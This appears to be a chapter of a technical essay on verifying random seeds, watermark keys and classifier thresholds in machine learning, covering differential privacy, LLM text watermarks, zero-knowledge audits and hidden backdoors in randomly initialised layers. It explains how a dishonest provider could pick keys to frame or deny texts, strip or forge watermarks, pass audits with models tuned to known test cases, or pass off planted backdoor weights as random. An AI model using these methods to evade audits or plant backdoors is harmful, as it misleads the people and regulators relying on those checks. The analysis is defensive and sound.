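Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, measured what seed selection is worth. They studied models trained with differential privacy, a method that uses noise to limit how much a result reveals about any one person. A randomised procedure F is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₀ and D₁ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

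P(F(D₀) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(F(D₁) ∈ S) + δ.

A small ε means the result is almost as likely without any one person's record as with it. To achieve this in training, the program limits each example's influence on the gradient and adds normally distributed noise to the total.

Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same models 500 times, changing only the seed. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for models that started from random weights and for a large model pretrained on other images.

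| Starting point and privacy setting | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no privacy noise | 76.03% | 77.56% | 79.64% | 3.61 |
| Random weights, ε = 4 | 57.90% | 60.20% | 63.47% | 5.57 |
| Pretrained model, no privacy noise | 98.17% | 98.32% | 98.33% | 0.16 |
| Pretrained model, ε = 4 | 97.79% | 98.00% | 98.12% | 0.33 |

With privacy noise and random starting weights, the best seed gives accuracy 3.3 points above the average. One published technique that the researchers retested improved accuracy by about one point, so the gain from a lucky seed could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better method. For the pretrained model, the choice of seed has little effect on accuracy.

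They then simulated a dishonest researcher who takes ten runs of the pretrained model, presents the best three as a new method, and presents three picked at random as the old one. Both sets come from the same method, so any improvement is false. A common rule of thumb counts an improvement as real if the averages differ by more than the combined spread of the two sets. It gave false alarms in 402 of 1,000 simulations at ε = 0.5, and in 345 without privacy noise. A proper significance test gave 191 and 141. About 50 would be normal, but the test couldn't correct for the seven runs that the researcher had hidden.

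When no private data is involved, a developer can reasonably search for the seed that gives the best model, since customers should want that model. The developer must disclose the search and measure the accuracy again on fresh data. With differential privacy, a developer who chooses the seed also chooses the noise, and the guarantee no longer holds. The probabilities in the definition are taken over the noise, so the guarantee covers only a procedure that draws its noise at random.

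Suppose a clinic counts 121 patients with some illness and publishes 123.4 after adding noise of 2.4. Anyone who learns the seed can recompute the noise, subtract it and recover the exact count. If they already know about the other 120 patients, they also learn about the last one. Publishing a favourite seed so that others can reproduce a model likewise lets anyone recompute and subtract the noise used in training.

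Keeping the chosen seed secret preserves some protection, but less than the developer claims. Under the simplest accounting method, picking one of ten models can reduce privacy as much as releasing all ten, so ten runs at ε = 4 would justify only a claim of ε = 40. The factor e^ε then rises from 55 to about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is too large to give any practical guarantee. Bao and Bindschaedler conclude that the seed must really be random.

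### Seeds that outsiders can guess

Random seeds also have to be unpredictable. Prabhu and colleagues, at Purdue University, examined how 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries set their seeds. Besides the fixed text in Keras, they found that PyTorch normally takes its seed from the operating system but falls back on the clock on 32-bit Windows. JAX makes users supply their own seed, which helps them repeat experiments but leaves security to them, though they may know little about it.

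The privacy libraries were more worrying, because they need secret noise. Only two of them, Opacus and Diffprivlib, offered a cryptographically secure source, and Opacus left it off by default because it is slow. The add-on that provides it had not been updated since 2021 and needed extra effort to work with current versions.

TensorFlow Federated lets many participants train a shared model while keeping their data on their own machines. A central server adds noise to the combined updates, but it seeds the noise generator with its clock time in microseconds. A participant who can work out the starting time to within ten seconds has ten million seeds to try, which an ordinary computer can do. The right seed reveals the noise in every round, and subtracting that noise exposes the updates it was supposed to hide. A tool for auditing privacy guarantees did not help Prabhu and colleagues spot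 such problems, because it reported about as many violations with a secure generator as with an insecure one.

A seed picked from a small range is as bad as one taken from a clock. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover seeds from finished pictures, which retain traces of their starting noise. The reference program for Stable Diffusion 3.5 picks from only 100,000 seeds, and the researchers found the right one for all 1,000 of their test pictures, in 85 seconds on average. Other programs accept much longer seeds, but PyTorch's generator for ordinary processors uses only the last 32 bits. For about 95 per cent of pictures from the sharing site CivitAI, the researchers could recover the seed in 140 minutes.

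That is about 500,000 seeds a second. At that rate, a full 64-bit search would take over a million years. A known seed does no harm for most pictures, but it made the prompt much easier to reconstruct, and some artists sell their prompts. The researchers reported the problem to the developers of the affected programs. Hugging Face, which maintains one of them, planned no immediate change.

Prabhu and colleagues sort attacks on randomness by target: the source of the seed, a library that the framework depends on, or the framework itself. At each level, an attacker may exploit an existing weakness or insert a new one. Access to the framework gives the most control, but changes there are easier to notice.

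Their tool, RNGGuard, is meant to help with both kinds. It searches a framework's source code for every function that uses random numbers. While the program runs, RNGGuard replaces insecure calls with versions that take their seed from the operating system and, for privacy noise, use a secure generator. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 22 seconds with the tool and 15 without it, an overhead of 47 per cent. With privacy noise, which already slows training, the overhead was 16.5 per cent.

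A second mode tests the numbers as the program uses them. This raised the time for a pass with privacy noise from 55 seconds to 571, or to 108 when the tests ran alongside the training and checked only every tenth sequence. The tests use samples of 100 numbers, and at that size the test for continuous distributions gives a warning only when the sample differs from the expected curve by at least about 0.16. The generator that makes 60 per cent of its noise positive differs by 0.1 on average, so most of its samples would pass. About one in a hundred samples from an untampered generator would trigger a false warning, which makes the occasional true one easy to dismiss.

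The lower-overhead mode is the more useful of the two because it repairs careless seeding without having to detect anything. It is weaker against sabotage because RNGGuard works by swapping functions in the program's memory, and malicious code in the same program could swap them back. Its seeds also come from the operating system, so outsiders can't guess them, but a customer can't recompute them either.

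## Watermark keys: values that must stay secret and still be shown honest

A provider can usually let customers check a random seed by publishing it afterwards. That doesn't work for a watermark key, which has to stay secret for as long as anyone relies on the watermark. The key also determines which texts count as machine-written, so anyone accused based on a watermark has good reason to ask how the provider chose the key.

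### How a keyed watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that many later watermarks follow. In the keyed version, the software hashes the secret key together with the token the model has just written, and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token and draws the next token as usual. Each new token changes the hash, so the lists change at each step.

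With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², or 7.4. If "big" and "large" are otherwise equally likely and only "big" is green, the model will write "big" 88 per cent of the time. When only one word fits, the watermark has little effect. A model that follows "Barack" with "Obama" 99.9 per cent of the time will still do so at least 99.2 per cent of the time when "Obama" is red.

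Detection requires the key but not the model. The key holder recomputes the lists for each position in a text, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (s − cT) / √(c(1 − c)T),

where T is the number of tokens, c is the green share of the vocabulary and s is the number of green tokens in the text. Someone who writes without the key should hit green about cT times, and z measures how far the count exceeds that in units of its normal variation. In a text of 200 tokens with c = 0.5, chance would give about 100 green tokens. If the count is 128, z is 28/√50, or about 4. By the usual bell-curve approximation, an innocent text exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 cases.

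Kirchenbauer and colleagues used this threshold on about 500 watermarked texts of 200 tokens each and detected 98.4 per cent of them. The texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, which gives a z of 8.4.

### What a dishonest key holder could do

Each new key recolours a text effectively at random, so for any fixed innocent text, about one key in 32,000 gives a z above 4. Someone who picks the key after seeing the text can therefore make it look machine-written by trying enough keys.

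Suppose Snoogle also sells a writing assistant, and a university asks whether it wrote a student's 200-token statement. The student wrote it alone. If Snoogle tries 100,000 keys, it has a 96 per cent chance of finding one that incriminates the student. Trying them all takes 20 million hashes, which one of the graphics cards in Bernstein and colleagues' curve search could compute in about an eighth of a second. Within an hour, the same card would probably find a key that gives the statement a z-score above 6, and Snoogle could tell the university that the odds against such a score are a billion to one.

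A higher threshold makes the search much harder. A single card would need thousands of years to match the average score of a genuinely watermarked text, although a company with 100,000 cards could do it within months. The threshold protects the student only if Snoogle had to announce it beforehand.

It is far easier for a company to falsely deny that its model wrote a text than to falsely claim that it did. If Snoogle's model writes something harmful, Snoogle can present almost any other key as its own, and the text will score like human writing.

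Snoogle could also select a key to influence what the model writes, and could do so before anyone had disputed a text. About one key in 1,000 puts a product's name on the green list after each of ten chosen words. With δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, the model would typically write the name after those words about 1.8 times as often as it would without a watermark.

The simplest fraud needs no search. Snoogle can report a z of 6 without calculating anything, and nobody without the key can show that the number is false.

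### Repeated phrases

The one-in-32,000 figure assumes that the tokens' colours are independent. Repeated word pairs break this assumption because a given key always assigns the same pair the same colour. Suppose one pair accounts for 20 of the 200 tokens. Half of all keys make all 20 green, and then only about 109 of the other 180 need to be green for z to exceed 4. About one key in 600 meets both conditions, so an innocent text of this kind is about 50 times easier to incriminate.

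Real texts can be much worse. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of an unwatermarked text about small insects. The text repeats word fragments so often that the standard formula put the probability of its score at 10⁻²¹.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each combination of words only once, and *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that this brought false alarms back to the predicted rate. But the bell curve is only an approximation. In tests for *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the z formula flagged 11.2, 6.8 and 2.4 per cent of 500 texts at three settings, all more than the theory allows.

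These details give a dishonest key holder more to choose from. After seeing a text, Snoogle could decide whether to count repeats, which passage to test and which threshold to apply. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) calibrate a detector by comparing a text's score with those of similar texts of known origin. They warn that their error guarantee fails if someone picks the comparison group after seeing the score. The provider therefore has to fix both the key and the whole scoring rule in advance.

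### Why the provider can't simply publish the key

Transparent derivation would deal with most of these frauds, because anyone could recompute the key and repeat the detection. But it would also let anyone forge the watermark. An unwatermarked text of 200 tokens has about 100 green ones, so a forger with the key would only need to change about 30 red tokens to green ones, for example by swapping in synonyms.

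Publication would also make the watermark easier to remove. Kirchenbauer and colleagues analysed a stricter version that never uses red tokens. They reasoned that someone who knows the lists could bring a 1,000-token text below the threshold by changing about 220 tokens, because each change can turn both the new token and the one after it red. Someone who doesn't know the lists would have to change about twice as many.

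One compromise is to publish each key after retiring it. Outsiders could then recheck every earlier verdict made with that key. But they could also forge watermarked texts that appear to date from that period, so a detection would count only if someone could prove that the text was recorded before the key was published. The recheck would also come too late for a student who needs an answer this week.

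### Fixing the key in advance

Snoogle could instead publish a commitment to its key. If the commitment is older than the disputed text, Snoogle can't have chosen the key to fit that text. It also can't switch to another key to deny that its model generated a text. To use the commitment in a dispute, Snoogle must either reveal the key to a court or auditor or give a zero-knowledge proof that the key it used matches the commitment.

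A commitment gives this protection only if Snoogle makes exactly one for each model and period, in a log that it can't edit. If it logged 100,000 commitments, it could search those keys as easily as new ones. A commitment also doesn't show that the model uses the key. The university could check this by asking the model for a new text and requiring Snoogle to detect the watermark in it with the committed key.

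Snoogle might still have committed to a key it chose for a purpose, such as promoting a product. To rule this out, it can mix its secret with public randomness. Snoogle first commits to a secret a. A public source then releases a random value b that nobody could have predicted, and the key is the hash of a and b. Snoogle chose a without knowing b, so it couldn't influence the key. Outsiders know b but not a, so they can't compute the key. Snoogle then has to prove in zero knowledge that it computed the key this way.

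This procedure shows that Snoogle fixed the key early and that the key is as good as random. It doesn't show that Snoogle kept a secret or made it hard to guess, and it doesn't stop Snoogle from reporting a false count.

### Proving that the detection is correct

*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) deals with false reports by attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each detection. For every token, the proof covers the hash of the key with the preceding tokens and the comparison that decides whether the token is green. It also covers the final count of green tokens. The text and the count are public while the key stays hidden, so anyone can check the proof and calculate z.

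For a text of 2,000 tokens, preparing and computing the proof took about 30 seconds for the green-list watermark and about 175 seconds for SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, which needs many more hashes per token. Checking a proof took less than two seconds. These times are reasonable for a dispute over one essay but too long for screening millions of messages.

SHA-256 and other common hash functions don't suit the arithmetic of such proofs, so Duan and colleagues replaced them with functions designed for it. The model has to use the same functions when it generates text, so a provider can't add PVMark to text it has already watermarked another way.

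PVMark also begins with a commitment to the key, which is supposed to stop an owner from denying a text by using a different key. This works only if each proof shows that the hidden key matches the commitment. The algorithm in the paper lists the text, the settings and the count as public inputs, but not the commitment. Without that check, Snoogle could search for a key that incriminates the student and then give a valid proof of the result. Even with it, the proof doesn't show that the owner drew the key at random.

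The exact count can also leak information about the key. Someone who can request proofs for their own texts could submit two that differ only in the last word. If the counts differ, the two words have different colours. A proof that revealed only whether z exceeds the threshold would leak much less.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

A public-key watermark would let anyone run the detection. As with a digital signature, the provider would keep one key secret and publish another for checking. Some earlier schemes hide a complete digital signature in the text, but a few edits to the text can make the signature unreadable.

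*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) spreads the evidence more widely. The provider signs a 32-bit identifier and enters it in a public registry. The identifier determines the answers to 96 yes-or-no questions. Each token in the text counts as a vote on one question, and the model favours tokens that count towards the right answer. To check a text, a reader counts the votes and compares the majority answers with those set by each registered identifier.

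Fu and colleagues generated texts of 2,000 tokens from 30 prompts. Their detector accepted all 30 unedited texts, and at least 29 of 30 after each kind of edit, such as deleting or replacing a tenth of the tokens. It also rejected all 90 texts that it should have. Even taken at face value, this last result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent.

The rejections are also hard to explain. An ordinary text should agree with any given identifier on about half of the questions, as Fu and colleagues point out. Their detector required only 50 per cent agreement, so it should have accepted about half of the ordinary texts, but it rejected them all. It did the same when the requirement was 30 per cent, which nearly every text should meet. Some other step in the program must have rejected them, and Fu and colleagues don't identify it.

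The more basic gap is that the prototype has no working public check. Fu and colleagues used a placeholder that lets anyone compute the votes, and with it anyone could write a text that matches a registered identifier. They name several cryptographic tools that might fill the gap but leave the construction to future work.

Their security analysis also considers only dishonest outsiders. A dishonest provider could look at an innocent text first, then choose an identifier that matches it and sign that. Ordinary texts in the experiment gave usable answers to about 85 questions. Among the 4.3 billion possible identifiers, at least one should match about 80 per cent of those answers by chance, and the strictest requirement tested was 70 per cent. The registry therefore needs reliable dates, just as a commitment does.

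| Procedure | Shows that the key was fixed early? | Shows that the detection is correct? | Shows that the key is random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the key and its derivation | Yes, from the publication date | Yes | Only if the derivation left little choice |
| Commitment | Yes | No | No |
| Commitment mixed with later public randomness | Yes | No | Yes |
| PVMark | Only if the proof covers a dated commitment | Yes | No |
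| DHMark | Only if the registry has reliable dates | Yes, once a public check exists | No |

A provider could combine the third and fourth procedures to establish all three properties without revealing the key. Even then, someone could subvert the generator the watermark relies on, as *Blind PRNG Hijacking* demonstrated.

### What deployed systems disclose

Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini models since 2024. It holds a tournament between candidate tokens instead of using a green list. Secret keys and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate gets a 0 or a 1 in each round, and a 1 beats a 0. The detector averages these values over the text. An average near one half suggests no watermark, and a higher average suggests a watermark.

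In August 2026 the EU's AI Act began to require providers to mark generated text so that software can detect it, and Anthropic introduced a version of SynthID-Text in its Claude models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the watermarked models but doesn't mention keys. It offers a private preview of the detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", partly because people also use Claude to proofread or translate their own writing.

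Google has published the method and code for SynthID-Text, but these don't reveal how Google or Anthropic manages its keys. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that outsiders can't verify how many keys there are, who holds them or how often they change. They also can't verify whether all customers share the same keys. If each customer had a separate key, the provider could trace a text to a customer by checking which key matched. Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a person or organisation, but nobody outside the company can confirm this.

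Separate keys would also cause more false alarms. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows that the error bound rises with the number of keys the detector tries. Even an honest provider that tested each text against 1,000 keys and reported any z above 4 would flag about 3 per cent of unwatermarked texts.

Outsiders have learned a little about Claude's keys by experiment. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) asked several Claude models to write out a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. The experiment used nine versions of the number, which differed only in the last digit. With a fixed key, that digit should shift the choice of fruit consistently. On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, the rate at which the model chose its favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points between digits. On Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet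 5, which had no watermark at the time, it varied by 7 and 12 points.

Anthropic later listed both models as watermarked. When Desyatirikov tested Sonnet 5 again, the variation had risen to 47 points and closely followed the pattern on Fable, as it would if the two models shared keys. But Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no effect, and an open model with no watermark had varied by 59 points in a similar test. Fable had also refused some versions of the number more often than others, so its result was inconclusive under the rules set beforehand. Desyatirikov considers a watermark with shared keys the most plausible explanation.

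Nemecek and colleagues argue that no external test can distinguish shared keys from individual ones. Two customers could use Desyatirikov's method as a partial test by running the same experiment and comparing results. Clearly different patterns on the same model would suggest different keys, but matching patterns would be less informative, since a provider could still reserve a special key for one person.

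The EU's voluntary code of practice requires its signatories to watermark texts of more than 200 tokens and to provide digitally signed detection results, but the evidence is often weak at that length. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models, with the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of unwatermarked texts. It detected only 39 per cent of watermarked texts at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 per cent at 400. A provider that accepted such a threshold could very easily select a key to incriminate a given text, because about one key in 100 would flag it.

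Delbianco and colleagues suggest that each signed result should name the detector version and the period in which the key was in use, which would make it harder for a provider to change its method between cases. But the signature shows only who issued the result, and naming a period doesn't fix the key unless the provider had already committed to that key. Nemecek and colleagues call for accredited auditors to examine how providers manage their keys. An auditor who watched a provider generate a key could confirm that it was random, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

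## Classifier thresholds: small numbers chosen by judgement

Thresholds, such as the cutoff on a watermark detector's z-score, rarely need to stay secret, so they should be easier to check than watermark keys. But someone chooses them by judgement, and that person may have other reasons for preferring one number to another.

### From a score to a decision

Some UK police forces use cameras that compare each passing face with those on a watchlist and score their similarity from 0 to 1. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, some of these systems ignore any score below 0.6. At that threshold, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's cameras in 2024–25 were correct.

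Engineers usually pick a target error rate, then look for the threshold that meets it on a validation set, a collection of cases with known answers kept out of training. The College of Policing, which writes guidance for police in England and Wales, advises that in most situations fewer than one in 1,000 passers-by should cause a false alert.

Suppose a bank's fraud detector holds any payment that scores above a threshold, and the bank will accept false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless payments. The bank runs the detector on 10,000 payments it knows are harmless, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold equal to the 101st score. Exactly 100 of the harmless payments then score above the threshold, unless some scores are tied.

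### Too small for a trapdoor, large enough for a favour

A threshold stored as a 32-bit number is too small to hold a trapdoor, which depends on a secret that nobody else can find by searching. The threshold has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and an ordinary computer can try them all quickly. By comparison, the verification key for a common signature scheme takes 256 bits. A threshold also treats any two payments with the same score alike, even if one contains a secret pattern. If a system responds to such a pattern, the cause must be in the model or the surrounding program.

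An insider can still select a threshold to suit one case whose score they already know. They have room to do this because a validation set measures the error rate only approximately. For a true rate p and n cases, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.01 × 0.99/10,000) ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points. Statisticians commonly treat anything within two standard errors as consistent with the target, so every threshold with a measured rate between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent looks defensible.

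Suppose the natural threshold is 0.900, and an employee who helps set it plans a payment that will score 0.905. The table uses invented scores to show how little has to change.

| Threshold | Harmless payments held, out of 10,000 | Measured false-alarm rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.895 | 110 | 1.1% | Holds a customer's payment that scores 0.896 |
| 0.900 | 100 | 1.0% | Natural threshold |
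| 0.906 | 90 | 0.9% | Lets through the employee's payment |

The employee could even propose 0.91 on the grounds that it is a round number. At that setting the detector would hold about 83 of the harmless payments, which is still within the range, and the bank would probably welcome the drop in false alarms. The employee could also target a known person whose payment scores just below 0.900, by lowering the threshold enough to hold it.

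Testing the chosen threshold on another 10,000 harmless payments would not reliably show whether it was chosen honestly. Even an honestly chosen threshold that flagged 1 per cent of the first set would be off by 0.2 percentage points or more on the second about one time in six. Using a million payments would narrow the expected range to 0.98–1.02 per cent, but few organisations have that many cases with reliable answers.

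However, the method works only for inputs that already score close to the natural threshold. It could release only the lowest-scoring fifth of the harmless payments that the bank would otherwise hold, and could hold about one in 500 of those that the bank would otherwise pass. It also changes the outcome for everybody else whose score falls in the same narrow range.

### Fixing the rule before anyone knows the scores

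The bank can remove this freedom by committing to the procedure instead of the number. It publishes the rule ("the 101st-highest score among 10,000 harmless payments"), including what to do about ties and rounding, and commits to the model, the validation set and the target rate. An auditor who later receives the model and the payments can recompute the threshold. The statistical uncertainty is as large as before, but the employee can no longer exploit it, because the rule allows only one threshold.

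An employee who already has both the model and the payments can calculate the scores privately, then choose which payments go into the validation set. The bank should therefore commit to the model first, and somebody else should then draw the validation payments at random.

A bank could also follow the rule and then secretly apply a different threshold to a friend. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) address this kind of cheating in *Accountable Algorithms*. They call a decision process procedurally regular if it applies announced rules consistently in every case, and they show how an organisation can prove this without disclosing the rules to the public.

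The method uses separate commitments to the decision rule, the data in a particular case and the decision. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision. If the bank published its commitment to the rule before the customer applied, it can't have adjusted the threshold for that customer. A court could later order the bank to open the commitments. If the bank refused or claimed to have lost the file, the court would know that something was wrong and could assume the worst.

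Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a consistently applied rule may still be bad policy. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, criticises them on this point, arguing that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than from the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory results. For example, a bank that committed to an unfair threshold at the start of the year could later prove that it had applied that threshold all year.

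### Zero-knowledge audits of accuracy and fairness

Newer schemes also try to prove properties of the results. In an accuracy audit, the provider proves that its hidden model's error rate on the auditor's cases does not exceed a stated limit. In a fairness audit, it might prove that the approval rates for two groups differ by no more than a stated amount. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a provider first commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed data and weights, with a proof that it is correct.

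Such a proof covers only the cases in the audit. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a provider who knows those cases beforehand can prepare a model that does well on them and badly elsewhere. One of their models passed with over 99 per cent accuracy but was right on fewer than 30 per cent of fresh cases. Of the nine published schemes they reviewed, three were vulnerable to this attack, and three more would be if the auditor used a public dataset.

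Their remedy has the same order as the bank's: the provider commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh cases at random, and only then does the provider prove its result. For a permitted error rate t and a margin δ, the auditor accepts a measured rate of up to t + δ. A model whose true rate is at most t will almost certainly pass, and one whose true rate exceeds t + 2δ will almost certainly fail. With n cases, the probability of either mistake is at most

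2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this probability is less than one in 1,000. A margin of 1 point needs 40,000 cases for the same confidence. The computation needed for the proof typically grows with the number of cases, so halving the margin roughly quadruples it. The auditor also has to collect new cases for every audit, because the provider has seen the old ones.

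For the fraud detector, a 2-point margin would guarantee only that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5 per cent. This bound is looser than necessary because the formula has to work for any error rate, and measured rates vary less between samples when errors are rare. An auditor who accepted up to 130 false alarms in 10,000 could rule out rates above about 1.7 per cent with similar confidence, according to the bell-curve approximation.

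The employee's threshold would pass either audit, since it causes fewer false alarms than the honest one. To expose it, the proof would have to cover the rule for choosing the threshold, by showing that exactly 100 of the committed validation payments score above the committed threshold and that the next-highest payment scores exactly at it. This also only requires counting scores, so it should take about as much computation as an accuracy audit of the same size.

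### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check customers' photos for known images of child sexual abuse during upload to iCloud. A program called NeuralHash would compare each photo with a database of fingerprints of such images. Apple could see nothing about the matches until an account passed a threshold number of them. Its staff would then review the matching photos.

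Apple (2021) published the reasoning behind the threshold. NeuralHash had produced 3 false matches in a test on 100 million harmless photos. Apple assumed a worse rate of one in a million, and that every customer's photo library was larger than the largest real one. To keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion, it chose an initial threshold of 30 matches.

Outsiders can roughly check this. If a library holds N photos and each has a small probability p of a false match, the chance of k or more false matches is about (Np)^k/k!, provided that Np is well below 1. For 100,000 photos and one error in a million, Np is 0.1, and a threshold of 8 brings the chance down to about one in four trillion. With the error rate that Apple measured, 5 matches would be enough. Larger libraries need the full calculation, which gives a threshold of about 30 for about six million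 photos. A threshold of 30 is therefore consistent with Apple's reasoning, but it depends heavily on a library size that Apple did not disclose.

The safety margin was also smaller than the two orders of magnitude Apple described, because the assumed error rate of one in a million is only about 33 times the measured rate of three in 100 million. A more serious doubt is whether false matches occur independently, as the calculation requires. NeuralHash is meant to recognise altered copies of the same picture, so thirty nearly identical photos of one harmless scene might all match the same entry.

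Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit, objected that nobody outside Apple knew anything about the test photos, except that about 500,000 of them were pornographic. A published formula can't compensate for this, because the measured error rate depends on which photos Apple chose.

Apple planned to prevent secret changes to the threshold. The threshold would be part of the same signed operating system on every device, Apple would publish its value for each version, and customers could check it on their own phones. Apple would then have risked discovery if it had used a threshold of 1 for a particular dissident. It abandoned the scanning system in 2022 after objections that governments could demand searches for other material.

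### Who chooses the target

British police changed the threshold of a facial recognition system twice within weeks in 2024, without any trickery. Officers use the system to compare pictures of suspects with about 19 million custody photos. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned that September that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change.

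Each setting met a reasonable target. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the setting in use, the system finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches when that person is in the database. But tests at some settings found almost 100 times as many false matches for Black women as for white women. No calculation can determine how many leads it is acceptable to lose in order to remove that difference.

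A published rule would at least have shown the public what the police had chosen. When Wilding and Boffey asked for the current threshold, the Home Office and the council refused to disclose it. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The police threshold was a disputed policy, and nothing suggests that anyone chose it to benefit or catch a particular person. There appears to be no documented case of a threshold chosen for that purpose. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because such a threshold would look like any other and the person who chose it could give a plausible reason.

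### The test data and the model behind the scores

The bank's procedure also requires someone to decide which payments are suitable for validation. The bank could use this year's payments or last year's, with or without refunds, and with or without foreign payments. These three decisions give eight possible validation sets. If the sets were independent, the highest of the eight resulting thresholds would typically be about 1.4 standard errors above the average, enough to let the employee's payment through. Thresholds from overlapping sets would vary less by chance, but they might differ for other reasons, since foreign payments may score higher than domestic ones.

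Test conditions can affect measured accuracy far more than chance does. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports two evaluations of Corsight's facial recognition software, both at a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale. The National Physical Laboratory found that the software recognised 89 per cent of the people it should have. Cambridge researchers who sent paid actors past Essex Police cameras found that it recognised 50.7 per cent. The two tests may have used different versions of the software, but a report could have given either figure as the accuracy at 55.

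A threshold also only has meaning for the model that produces the scores. According to Biometric Update, campaigners discovered that Essex Police had justified a threshold of 0.6 with tests of another company's algorithm. Retraining a model can shift its scores too, so the bank has to repeat the whole procedure whenever it retrains or replaces its fraud detector.

Even a correctly computed threshold does not protect against a backdoor in the model. The bank could recompute the threshold for Snoogle's loan classifier as often as it liked without detecting the backdoor.

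## Generating a random value so that others can check it

The bank could check its threshold because a published rule led to exactly one number. An honestly generated random layer could contain almost any values, so the bank has no right answer to compare it with. That leaves the three remedies Goldwasser and colleagues suggest: the bank supplies the random numbers, Snoogle proves that it drew them correctly, or several servers generate them together.

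Each remedy covers only the random numbers, so the bank also needs proof that Snoogle ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach also suits only a customer who lacks computing power. If the bank hires Snoogle for its expertise, Snoogle also writes the training program, so the bank has no agreed procedure to check the training against.

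The simplest remedy is for the bank to supply the seed, because 256 bits fit in an email. The bank should send it only after Snoogle has committed to the program and the data, since otherwise Snoogle could adjust those to suit the seed. The bank would then have good reason to trust the draw, but a loan applicant or a regulator would have to take it on trust that the bank hadn't tried 5,000 seeds before choosing one.

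### Raw random numbers and short seeds

Snoogle could not prove its honesty by handing over every random number it used. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the Fourier backdoor stays hidden even when the attacker reveals the randomness along with the finished classifier.

The reason is that Snoogle can work backwards from the weights to the random numbers. An honest program can make a normally distributed weight by drawing a number u between 0 and 1 and finding the point on the bell curve with a fraction u of the area to its left. If u is 0.6915, the weight is 0.5. Snoogle can start from a planted weight of 0.5 and calculate that u must be 0.6915. Doing this for the whole planted layer gives it a list of raw numbers from which the honest program produces that layer. Lu and Waters (2022), in *How to Sample a Discrete Gaussian (and more) from a Random Oracle*, call a sampling method "explainable"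 if such a backward calculation exists. They wanted the property for designing cryptosystems, but a cheat can also use it to pass off planted weights as random.

Now suppose the contract requires the layer to be the output of a named public generator, run on a 256-bit seed that Snoogle publishes. Snoogle can still work back from its planted layer to a list of raw numbers, but it also needs a seed that the generator expands into that list. Such a seed almost certainly doesn't exist, because a layer with a million weights uses millions of raw bits and the generator can produce at most 2²⁵⁶ different lists. When the bank runs the generator on whatever seed Snoogle has published, the result doesn't match the layer it received.

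This is consistent with the undetectability theorems, which show that an attacker can imitate an honest procedure whose result only has to look random. The attacker can no longer imitate the procedure once it also has to produce a matching seed.

The comparison must be exact or very nearly exact. Computers differ slightly in how they round, and *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes handling this with high precision and a very small tolerance. Too large a tolerance would make a backdoor possible again. In the earlier Fourier example, the key had length 20 and occupied 100 entries. Changing each of the corresponding weights by at most 0.0025 can move any row to the nearest half-integer. If the bank ignored differences below 0.003, Snoogle could generate an honest layer from a published seed, alter it into a planted one and pass the check. The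 contract should therefore specify the rounding as well.

### A subverted generator

Recomputing the value is a reliable check only if the bank's copy of the generator is sound. If Snoogle has tampered with its own copy, the bank will notice if it recomputes the value on its own machine with a copy from another source. But if both take their copy from the same compromised library, the results will match and the bank won't detect the tampering.

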